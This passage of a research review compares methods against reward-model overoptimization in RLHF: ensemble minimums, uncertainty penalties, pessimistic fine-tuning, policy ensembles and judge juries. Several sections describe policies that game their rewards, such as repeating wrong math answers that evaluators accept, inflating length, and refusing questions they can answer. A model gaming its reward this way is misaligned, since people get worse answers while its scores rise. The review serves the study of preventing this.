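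Each ensemble had five reward models, each with 44 million parameters in most experiments. All started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels. They differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Training each model on only part of the data would have made them differ more, but Coste and colleagues rejected this because less data makes each model worse.

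In best-of-n sampling with noisy labels and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the gold score eventually fell when responses were selected by a single reward model or by the mean, but not when they were selected by the minimum or the penalty. All three rules ended with a much higher gold score than the average single model, by up to about 75% with noisy labels and 30% with clean ones. The clean labels are a weaker test of whether pessimism prevents overoptimization, because the researchers found overoptimization hard to observe in best-of-n without label noise.

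Overoptimization was harder to eliminate with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the uncertainty penalty only reduced it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the policy's final gold score. The ensemble therefore still needed a KL penalty, but a much smaller one that constrained the policy far less.

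The researchers also compared the ensemble's final responses, prompt by prompt, with those obtained using single reward models. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the gold model scored the ensemble's response higher when 25% of the labels were wrong.

| Method and size of each reward model | Mean | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million parameters | 57.7 | 61.3 |
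| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-n, the mean alone accounts for most of the improvement, so much of the benefit came from averaging out noise rather than from pessimism. In PPO, which moves the policy much further, the mean of the smallest models was barely better than a single model, but the penalty still won 59% of the comparisons. Pessimism therefore seems to matter most under strong optimization, as the comparison with value estimates would suggest.

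Measurements of the ensemble's disagreement support the proposed mechanism. As PPO trained a policy on the ensemble's mean score, the variance between the models' scores rose about 2.5-fold with noisy labels and almost threefold with clean ones, because the policy was moving toward responses that the models scored differently. With an uncertainty penalty of only λ = 0.1, the variance rose by about 20% with noisy labels. But the penalty rewards low variance, so the small increase shows that PPO responded to the penalty, not that the policy's responses were scored accurately.

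The results held up under several changes. With the small KL penalty, the pessimistic policies stayed close to their best gold score even when Coste and colleagues extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps. Four models did about as well as five and noticeably better than three. Results varied little across a reasonable range of λ. With clean labels, the policy trained on the reward model that did worst on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, while policies trained on some of the better models did, so developers could not have avoided the problem by keeping the model with the lowest validation loss.

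Like the proxies, the gold model is a neural network built on a pretrained language model, so a response that both wrongly score highly counts as a good response. In one example, the task was to name the airport closest to Seattle. PPO with a single reward model produced a long answer that repeated the same claims about a major hub. The two pessimistic policies produced more varied answers, but one placed Seattle–Tacoma airport 43 miles from the city and the other placed it 70 miles east, when the real distance is about 14 miles. These errors may be due to the policies' small size, but the experiment does not show whether human readers would have rewarded the answers.

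Another limitation is that Coste and colleagues simulated label noise by reversing labels at random, so the wrong labels did not consistently favor any kind of response. Human annotators may make the same mistake repeatedly, for example by preferring long or confident answers, and every member of an ensemble would learn it. The experiment could not test whether pessimism protects against such errors. It also used only one dataset, and the reward models were not retrained on new human labels as the policy changed.

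### Training on the lowest score or the highest

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, tested pessimism without a gold model. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B with PPO and evaluated it on 16 standard benchmarks. Their ensemble was a single network with five output heads, each trained on a different fifth of the preference data. Each head predicted a mean score and a standard deviation, and the training loss kept the heads on a common scale.

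The simplest comparison trained one policy with the highest of the five scores as its reward and another with the lowest. Training on the lowest score gave better results than training on the highest on 12 benchmarks and worse results on three, with one tie. The policy trained on the highest score improved faster at first on some tasks, then got worse. Training on the mean gave results between the two, and that policy also tended to decline after about 800 steps.

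Yan and colleagues suggested that underestimating a good response does little harm because a prompt usually has many good responses, and the policy can learn another one. But overestimating a bad response can draw the policy in the wrong direction. Fujimoto and colleagues made nearly the same argument for TD3.

The full method combined the lowest score with a nominal score, which was the mean prediction of whichever head reported the smallest standard deviation:

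training objective = w × expected nominal score + (1 − w) × lowest expected score

Setting w to 1 gives ordinary RLHF with the nominal score, and setting it to 0 gives pure pessimism. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the policy solved 33.2% before PPO. After 800 steps it solved 31.5% with the nominal score alone, 35.7% with pure pessimism and 36.4% with w = 0.6. The effect was smaller on the other 14 accuracy benchmarks, where the nominal score and pure pessimism differed by less than two percentage points.

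Another experiment suggests that part of the benefit may come from weaker training signals. The researchers replaced every head's score with random noise and trained for 200 steps. Performance fell on nearly all the benchmarks. It fell most with a random reward, less with the lowest of the random scores, and least with a constant reward. Random scores contain no information about quality, so the minimum could not have helped by identifying bad responses. But it varies less than a single random score, which makes it closer to a constant reward, from which PPO can learn almost nothing. A pessimistic reward could therefore look safer partly because it changes the policy less. The comparison between the highest and lowest scores cannot rule this out.

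Benchmark accuracy also differs from the target in the experiment by Coste and colleagues because it doesn't depend on a second reward model's scores. But most of these benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, not whether people like the responses. A decline on them is harmful, but it isn't direct evidence that human approval fell while the reward-model score rose.

### A formula that contains all three rules

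Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed mathematically how the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty relate to one another. They start from a probability distribution p over the possible rewards for a response. With an ensemble, p can give each member's score the same probability. They then consider how low the average reward could be if p is wrong. If Q is any other distribution over the possible rewards, the pessimistic reward is

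the smallest value, over all Q, of E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p)

Here E_Q[r] is the average reward under Q, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from p. Q has to stay close to p when β is large, but as β shrinks, Q can put nearly all its weight on the worst outcome.

One can find the smallest value by defining a distribution Q* that multiplies the probability of each reward r by exp(−r/β) and then divides by E[exp(−r/β)], the average of that factor under p, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The definition of KL divergence then gives, for every Q,

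E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q, p) = β × KL(Q, Q*) − β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it equals zero when Q is Q*. The pessimistic reward is therefore

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For very large β, exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so its average is close to 1 − mean/β. The logarithm of that average is close to −mean/β, and multiplying by −β gives the mean.

For very small β, the lowest score r_min dominates the average. Taking exp(−r_min/β) out of the average turns the formula into

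r_min − β log(average of exp(−(r_i − r_min)/β))

With k models, the average in parentheses lies between 1/k and 1, so the second term adds at most β log k to r_min. As β approaches zero, this addition disappears, leaving the ensemble minimum.

The variance penalty follows if p is a normal distribution. The average of exp(−r/β) is then exactly exp(−mean/β + variance/(2β²)), and the pessimistic reward is

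mean − variance/(2β)

This is the uncertainty penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it is an approximation that leaves out terms for skewness and higher moments.

Response B from the earlier example shows how good the approximation is. Its five scores were 5, 4, 3, 2 and −1:

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.38 | 2.39 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
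| 0.5 | −0.20 | −1.64 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −18.60 |

B's exact reward falls from near the mean of 2.6 toward the minimum of −1 as β shrinks. Response A's reward is 2 at every β, so A ranks above B whenever β is below about 3.9. The variance penalty is accurate for large β, but for small β it can give B a reward far below its lowest score, such as −18.60, which no weighting of the five scores could produce.

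For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF, though they note that the two can differ. Developers would then not have to tune λ. But Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in their main PPO runs, for which the formula gives λ = 50, while they used 0.5 for the uncertainty penalty. With a β of 0.01 and five models, the exact formula stays within 0.016 of the minimum, so following the theory would in effect mean using the minimum. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for an ensemble whose variance doesn't match its real uncertainty. A variance from five models is also a rough estimate, with a relative error of about 71% even if the scores are normally distributed.

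The derivation explains what the three rules have in common, but it doesn't establish that reward models need pessimism. By averaging over the uncertainty in the reward, Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula with the opposite sign, β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward of an uncertain response. Pessimism follows only if one chooses to guard against the worst case, and the reason to do so is the evidence that policies exploit errors. The paper has no experiments of its own, but it uses the formula to interpret the finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the minimum can do worse than the mean, since the minimum discards everything in the distribution except its lowest value.

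### Making one reward model pessimistic

An ensemble minimum considers only the few reward models that developers happened to train. Many other reward models would fit the same preference labels, and some would give a suspicious response a much lower score. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, designed a method that searches for such a model directly. The method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt, a language model writes 64 responses, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Training then changes the reward model to reduce this loss:

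loss = score of the chosen response − score of a reference response + w × loss on the preference labels

The first two terms lower the score of the response that best-of-n currently selects, relative to an ordinary response. The third term, which has a weight of 10 in the experiments, keeps the reward model consistent with the labels. As the scores change, best-of-n selects different responses, and training lowers their scores too. A response keeps a high score only if lowering that score would make the model fit the labels worse.

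Xu and colleagues proved a guarantee for best-of-n with a reward model that solves this problem exactly. With high probability, the resulting policy's true quality falls short of that of any other best-of-n policy the data cover by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The data cover a policy if reward models that agree with the truth on the data must also agree reasonably well on that policy's responses. The proof requires coverage only for the good policy used as the benchmark, not for every policy that a search might find. This is the main theoretical advantage of pessimism, because a pessimistic model can give a low score to a bad policy that lies outside the data.

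The guarantee also assumes that the network can represent the true reward, so it does not cover misspecification. The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, so the bound is of little use for estimating how much data a real system would need.

The main experiment used language models and reward models with 1 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the policy won after PPO, with its KL divergence from the reference policy in parentheses.

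| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the policy. The pessimistic model prevented this even though the policy moved 114 nats from its reference. The pessimistic model had been fine-tuned only against best-of-64 sampling, which moves a policy about 3.2 nats from the model that generates the samples, so the protection extended well beyond the search used in training. The experiment also shows that distance from the starting policy is not harmful in itself. Adding a KL penalty made the policy trained on the pessimistic reward worse.

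In practice, though, 40.8% is hardly better than the 40.2% that the ordinary reward model reached with a KL penalty. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the PET policy's summaries to those of the ordinary policy with a KL penalty 57.2% of the time. PET was about even with DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. PET did better on a task where the policy had to continue movie reviews in a positive tone and a known classifier supplied the true score. It reached 98.3%, against 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for DPO. With a second run included, PET's average fell to 96.1%.

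PET also raised the best-of-n win rate on the summarization task, from 32.0% to 39.2% with 64 responses. But the ordinary model's win rate was still rising between 16 and 128 responses, so it was not overoptimizing yet. The improvement shows that the fine-tuned model chose better summaries, while the evidence that pessimism prevents a collapse comes from PPO.

### An ensemble of policies

DPO, or direct preference optimization, treats the policy itself as a reward model. When a policy maximizes a reward with a KL penalty of weight β, the reward must equal

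r(x, y) = β × log(new probability of y / starting probability of y) + a constant for the prompt

DPO therefore adjusts the policy until this implied reward predicts the preference labels. It can overoptimize even though it never optimizes against a separate score. The loss can keep improving while the policy's responses get worse.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies the ensemble minimum to these implied rewards. Its method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains one policy on each part with a slightly more cautious version of DPO. After a correction that puts the policies' implied rewards on a common zero point, the combined policy makes each response's probability proportional to the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it.

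Suppose three members give one response probabilities of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, and another response probabilities of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.05. If the correction is the same for every member, the combined policy writes the second response 2.5 times as often as the first, because their lowest probabilities are 0.05 and 0.02. Averaging the probabilities would favor the first response by two to one. The system draws a response from the first member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability divided by the first member's. It accepts the first response 10% of the time and the second 83% of the time. It tries again after each rejection, so sampling takes longer the more the members disagree.

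Barla and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the combined policy falls short of any comparison policy by at most roughly

√(C* × e^R × number of prompts × (number of responses)² / N)

on the objective that balances true reward against KL divergence, ignoring logarithmic factors and less important terms. R is the largest possible reward, and N is the number of comparisons. C* measures how well the data cover the comparison policy, and it is large if that policy often writes responses that are rare in the data. For ordinary DPO, the corresponding quantity depends on the worst-covered policy of all. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO also avoided that dependence, but their guarantees required knowledge of the distribution that produced the responses. Developers often lack this knowledge because they train on responses from other companies' models.

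The proof applies only to the tabular case, with a finite number of prompts and responses and no sharing of information between them. Real language models can write far too many different responses for the bound to be useful. The theorem also requires a large ensemble, with 84 members for 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure.

The experiments used far fewer members, three for a Llama model and two each for the models called Zephyr and Mistral. On a public dataset with responses from many language models, including GPT-4, DPO's win rate against the starting model rose for the first few rounds of training and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and then stayed level. With each method at its best round of training, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons when training Llama, against 70.7% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods. When training Mistral, it won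 87.2%, against 82.8%. These large-scale experiments took the minimum at each word piece as the model wrote, which is faster than sampling whole responses but differs from the procedure in the proof.

Adding more members made the Zephyr and Mistral ensembles worse because each member learned from less data. Double Q-learning has the same problem when its two tables split their experience. PEPO gives each member less data to make their errors independent. Coste and colleagues trained each of their five reward models on the full dataset, but the models shared its mistaken labels and the same pretrained starting point.

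## The view that ensembles remove only the errors their members do not share

On a middle view, the remedies work on reward models, but only against part of the error. The score a reward model gives a response is the response's true quality plus an error. Some of that error is the same for every member of an ensemble (shared error), and the rest differs between members (member-specific error). Averaging the members' scores cancels much of the member-specific error, and taking the minimum or penalizing uncertainty responds to the spread in scores that this error creates, but none of these rules removes shared error.

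In the earlier example, five reward models all scored response A at 2 and disagreed about response B. Suppose there are two more responses. C is a bad response worth 0 that all five models score at 6, and D is a good response worth 7 that they disagree about.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Penalty with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5, 4, 3, 2, −1 | 2.6 | −1 | 0.48 |
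| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 9, 8, 7, 5, 4 | 6.6 | 4 | 4.88 |

If the choice is between A, B and C, every rule picks C. C's scores have no spread, so the penalty is zero whatever the value of λ, and adding more members with the same error would change nothing. Pessimism can even do harm. When D is included, the mean correctly ranks it first, but the minimum and the penalty rank C first, because they lower D's reward and leave C's unchanged. A pessimistic reward steers the policy toward responses on which the models agree, including those they all score wrongly.

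The scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If C really were worth 6, five accurate models would produce the same row of the table. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove in general that counting a shared error as true quality leaves every score unchanged, so detecting the error requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task

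The main evidence for the middle view comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). Earlier ensembles of reward models usually started from one pretrained language model, so their members were already very similar before training on preference data. To measure how much this matters, the researchers pretrained five copies of T5 from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies at each size had the same architecture and drew on the same collection of web text. They differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and determined which part of the text each was trained on.

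The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensembles. Pretrain ensembles combined models from five different pretraining runs, while fine-tune ensembles combined models from the same pretraining run that differed only in their fine-tuning seed.

In the first of three tasks, TL;DR, the policy summarizes Reddit posts, and in the second, Helpfulness, it writes a digital assistant's next reply. The reward models for both tasks learned from human preferences. In the third task, XSum/NLI, the policy summarizes news articles, and the reward model scores whether the article supports the summary.

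On held-out examples from the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more when used to select responses. In one test, a reward model chose the best of 64 TL;DR summaries, and other reward models scored its choice. This is a double estimator, used here to measure the error rather than correct it. The table gives average scores for the 3-billion-parameter models.

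| Who scores the chosen summary | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 |

Unselected summaries averaged 0.67. Selection therefore improved the summaries by 2.21 points when measured by the scores of the model that chose them, but by 1.68 points, about a quarter less, when measured by the scores of models from other pretraining runs. Scores from models from the same run revealed less than half of that overestimate. Even 1.68 may be too high, because it still includes any error common to all the pretraining runs.

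Two models from different pretraining runs picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models from the same run. During RLHF, the models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak. So far the results favor ensembles, since the remedies depend on disagreement between members.

### Why the scores need a common zero

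Before combining the scores, the researchers had to deal with the arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores. The formula only compares responses to the same prompt, so the zero can differ between prompts as well as between models. Giving every model the same overall average would therefore not solve the problem.

Suppose three models score two responses to one prompt. They give the first response 3, 3 and 3, and the second 5, 4 and −1. Taking the minimum ranks the first response higher, by 3 to −1, because the third model gives the second such a low score. Now suppose the third model adds 10 to both of its scores. It still scores the first response four points higher than the second, but the first now has scores of 3, 3 and 13, and the second has 5, 4 and 9. The minimum now ranks the second response higher, by 4 to 3, because the third model's scores no longer set either minimum. The median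 has a similar defect, since it too depends on which model's score lies in the middle. The difference between the two means stays the same, because the constant raises both means equally.

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a term to the training loss for each pair of responses:

extra loss = η × (score of the preferred response + score of the rejected response)²

With η set to 0.01, this term gently pulls the two scores toward a sum of zero. Scores of 7 and 5 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and −1, but they incur a penalty of 1.44 instead of zero. Each model's zero therefore falls near the midpoint of the responses people compared, so a low score means roughly the same thing from one model as from another. The factuality models did not need this correction because they learned from labels on single examples, which fix the zero.

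### Gains from the two kinds of ensemble

As their main evaluator, the researchers used T5-XXL, a larger reward model with 11 billion parameters, trained on the same preference data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which it scored the best-of-n response above a response from the starting policy. The researchers drew 64 samples per prompt for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

| Task and size of each reward model | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, minimum |
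|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| TL;DR, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| TL;DR, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Helpfulness, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Helpfulness, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| Helpfulness, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

When they used the mean, both kinds of ensemble beat a single model in every row, and the pretrain ensemble always beat the fine-tuning ensemble. With the largest models on TL;DR, different fine-tuning seeds added 2.0 points and different pretraining seeds added 4.7. Five models with 770 million parameters each did about as well on TL;DR as one model with 3 billion.

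The rule for combining the scores mattered less than the source of the diversity. For the largest pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, the win rate was 90.0% with the mean, 89.5% with the mean minus one standard deviation, 88.9% with the median and 88.3% with the minimum. With the smallest models on that task, the two pessimistic rules, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation, did slightly better than the mean. On Helpfulness, the minimum was last or tied for last in every ensemble, and for the smallest fine-tune ensemble it was marginally worse than a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the minimum inferior overall.

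This comparison is a weak test of pessimism because best-of-64 moves a policy only 3.2 nats. Coste and colleagues went to 8.4 nats and found their clearest evidence for pessimism under heavy optimization. When optimization is light, an ensemble may only need to average out noise.

RLHF applies more optimization pressure, and policies trained with it against single reward models clearly overoptimized. The next table gives the T5-XXL score of the final Helpfulness policy when trained with the smallest reward models, where each ensemble's reward is the mean of its members' rewards. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further from its starting point.

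| KL weight | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Scores fall by the end of all three columns. The pretrain ensemble reached a higher score, then began to fall later and fell much less. Pessimism did not reliably reduce the decline. At the lowest KL weight, subtracting one standard deviation raised the fine-tune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. With larger reward models, the T5-XXL score of policies trained on pretrain ensembles did not fall within the range tested.

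That last result depends on which model evaluates the policy. T5-XXL was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could have learned the same errors. The study therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data, to judge which response was better. By PaLM 2's judgments, ensembles still beat single models, but RLHF showed more overoptimization, with win rates that fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The T5-XXL evaluation had missed part of this decline. PaLM 2 may also share errors with the reward models, so its judgments probably miss some of the decline too.

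On the factuality task, ensembles improved little on single models, and pretraining their members separately made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggested that every reward model for this task gives high scores to the same simple strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Failures that every member rewarded

The researchers then looked for specific ways the trained policies had drifted from both the starting policy and the human examples, and found five. They compared the policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble with the policies trained on each of its members. The reward models had 770 million parameters.

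On Helpfulness, about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and the share was about the same for preferred and rejected responses. After RLHF, the ensemble's policy answered with lists about 50% of the time, as did three of the five policies trained on single members. On TL;DR, training amplified two small differences in the data, where preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more from the original post. The ensemble's policy doubled the length of its summaries and a measure of how much they copied.

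By contrast, training for factuality quickly made summaries shorter and left fewer numbers in them, both with the ensemble and with each of its members. Omitting the number of people arrested, for example, avoids getting it wrong but makes the summary less informative.

The evidence for shared error is strongest for the two summarization tasks and less clear for the lists. Two of the five members did not produce the same surge in lists when the researchers trained a policy on each of them alone, and the published comparison used only the mean. The minimum score might have reflected those two members' scores, if they did score lists lower. A list is also not always a worse answer, so a rise in lists from 8% to 50% shows that the policy moved far from the examples, but not how much quality it lost.

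Eisenstein and colleagues pointed to earlier research on neural network ensembles to explain why the members agree. These ensembles give useful estimates of uncertainty near the boundary between classes, where small differences between members change the prediction, but they tend to be overconfident far from the training data. RLHF moves a policy away from that boundary into regions where all the reward models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) gives the same reason for expecting ensembles to reduce but not eliminate overoptimization.

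A shared error can defeat a disagreement penalty even when disagreement grows. Suppose two reward models learn from summaries of 20 to 40 words, in which slightly longer ones tend to win, but extra length beyond 40 words does not improve a summary. One model adds 0.10 points per extra word and the other adds 0.12. If both give a 40-word summary the same score and continue these lines, a 100-word summary scores 6.0 points higher under the first model and 7.2 points higher under the second. The minimum therefore rises by 6.0. The mean rises by 6.6 and the variance by only 0.36, so a variance penalty with λ = 0.5 removes just 0.18 of the gain in the mean.

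This explanation fits length and copying well, because the preference data contained a slight trend that the models could extend. It fits lists less well, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. The reward models may have picked up the preference for lists through some related feature, but the experiments did not test this.

### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n, and in PPO with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion and pointed to several differences in design. They used human preferences, which can contain consistent errors, whereas Coste and colleagues used labels from a gold reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the final policies' outputs instead of relying on scores alone.

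The two studies also measured the trade-off with KL divergence differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the scores during a training run. A policy partway through a run may not yet have the highest reward possible at its KL divergence, so it may not have fully exploited the reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL weight, roughly until it stopped improving, which gave their policies more opportunity to find errors.

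Neither study shows how well a minimum over a pretrain ensemble would hold up under strong optimization. Coste and colleagues tested the minimum with PPO but used only fine-tune ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues had pretrain ensembles but published the minimum's results only for best-of-n.

### Four evaluators with the same weakness

More recent experiments often replace the trained reward model with a general language model as a judge. Developers can then combine models from different companies, which differ in architecture and training data as well as in random seed. If those differences were enough to keep the models from making the same errors, such an ensemble should resist exploitation better than one built from copies of T5.

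Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote solutions, and an evaluator without access to the correct answers was given each one with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator assigned to "Yes". When the model was its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as high as with training on the true answers.

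When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or stating that it was the only logical conclusion. The evaluator accepted them although they were wrong.

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself, Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

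This was a fairly demanding test of averaging, because an average of logarithms gives a lot of weight to an evaluator that assigns a low probability. If three evaluators put the probability of "Yes" at 0.99 and the fourth puts it at 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. But Rentschler and Roberts did not try taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement. Also, one of the four evaluators was the model being trained, and another, SmolLM3, had already proved exploitable on its own.

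Adding evaluators had failed, but adding outside information worked. Accuracy stayed stable when 10% of the evaluation prompts included the true answer, and it declined only slightly when 1% did. The middle view predicts this, because a known answer can contradict an error that all the evaluators share.

### A jury that rejects the same right answers

Ensemble members can also share errors that make their scores too low. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A model earned 1 point for an answer that the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected and 0.5 for "I don't know". Models trained with a lenient judge learned to answer everything, so Yue and Vance raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

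At that threshold, the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The untrained Llama model gave only twelve such answers to the 750 training questions, and one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected eleven of them. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it could name before, although none of these questions had appeared in training. When the researchers prevented it from writing "I don't know", it named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so it had not forgotten most of them.

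Yue and Vance also trained models on a majority vote of five judges from different developers, again set to accept 35% of answers. The table shows the percentage of known former-state capitals that the models refused to give after training.

| Grader | Qwen model | Llama model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 2 |
| Answer key with random rejections, for equal abstention | 19 | 50 |
| Single judges, range over four | 53–82 | 89–98 |
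| Majority of five judges | 85 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge | 0 | 0 |
| The untrained model's own most frequent answer | 9 | 11 |

By the usual measure, the jury was better than any single judge. It had a 96% chance of scoring a random right answer above a random wrong one for the Qwen model's answers and a 90% chance for the Llama model's, compared with 90–94% and 82–87% for the single judges. But it still rejected eleven of the twelve former-state answers from the Qwen model and ten of the twelve from the Llama model. Voting removed errors that individual judges made but kept the one they shared. When one judge rejected a right answer on PopQA, the dataset behind these questions, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88% of cases.

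To check that these twelve verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of verdicts and changed only those twelve. In a lenient version, the Llama model refused 5% of the capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all.

Errors particular to one judge did much less damage. If a judge wrongly rewarded an answer that the other judges rejected, the model learned to give that answer to the same training question, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The figure rose to 26% when the comparison also included errors the judges shared. In this experiment, an ensemble would mainly remove the errors that had the least effect on new questions.

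The result also weakens an argument for pessimism. Fujimoto and colleagues, and later Yan and colleagues, expected underestimates to do little harm because the policy can choose something else. But a factual question may have only one right answer, and here the alternative was to refuse. With the same thresholds, a rule requiring all five judges to accept an answer would have rejected every answer the majority rejected, and probably more.

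The random rejections show that strictness accounts for some of the damage. A looser jury would have rejected only two of the twelve answers from the Qwen model and four from the Llama model, but Yue and Vance did not train a model on it. They also tested only short factual answers, so it is unclear whether shared errors spread the same way when a policy writes longer responses.

### Whether more diversity could close the gap

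Supporters of ensembles can reply that these studies used the wrong members or combined them badly. The members of a pretrain ensemble in the T5 experiments had different pretraining seeds but shared an architecture, a source of web text and preference labels. Changing the seed alone had more than doubled the benefit on TL;DR with the largest models, so members that differed in more ways might do better still. Pretraining several language models from scratch is expensive, but developers could use models that other companies have already trained.

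The experiments with judges from several developers count against the strong form of this reply, since the policies still exploited or inherited errors that most of the judges shared. A better selection of judges might still help. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the models lost none of the capitals, so not every available judge shared the error. However, as Afrin and Shihab observe, making the members' errors more diverse does not remove any part they still share.

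Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to build diversity into a single reward model. They copied parts of the network to create eight "experts", one always active and seven that process different inputs. They trained the model on preference data, then merged the experts into one network of the original size. They tested a model with 1.1 billion parameters and either four or six of the seven specialized experts active during training. After merging, it generally produced policies with higher gold scores than four-member ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the uncertainty penalty. Those scores still fell after their peak, but with an unmerged version that had six active experts, the gold score generally rose throughout the 3,000 training steps.

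These results leave the source of the improvement uncertain. All eight experts started from the same weights, so they may have been no more independent than the members of a fine-tune ensemble. The gold model was larger than the reward models but was trained on the same preference data. In the earlier study, the same overlap in training data kept T5-XXL from detecting part of the overoptimization.

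Developers can also use disagreement among judges to decide which responses to train on. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, with language models as judges scoring the answers against written criteria. A plain average of several judges did not beat the best single judge. Another version gave more weight to confident judges and left out of each training update the responses on which the judges disagreed most. This version beat training with any single judge on the benchmarks HealthBench and GPQA Diamond.

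Filtering out disputed responses avoids one drawback of pessimism, which gives a good response such as D a low reward just because the judges disagree about it. But the filter keeps responses the judges agree on, so C would pass with its score of 6.

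## The view that the two errors have different causes

A sceptic can accept that maximizing over noisy estimates favours options whose value is overestimated, and still doubt that the remedies work on reward models. On this view, the two kinds of error have different causes. Errors in value estimates grow because each estimate helps to train others, and they shrink when the agent tries an overrated action and learns from the result. Neither happens with a fixed reward model. Its damaging errors are mostly systematic mistakes about unfamiliar responses, and a second model trained in the same way is likely to repeat them.

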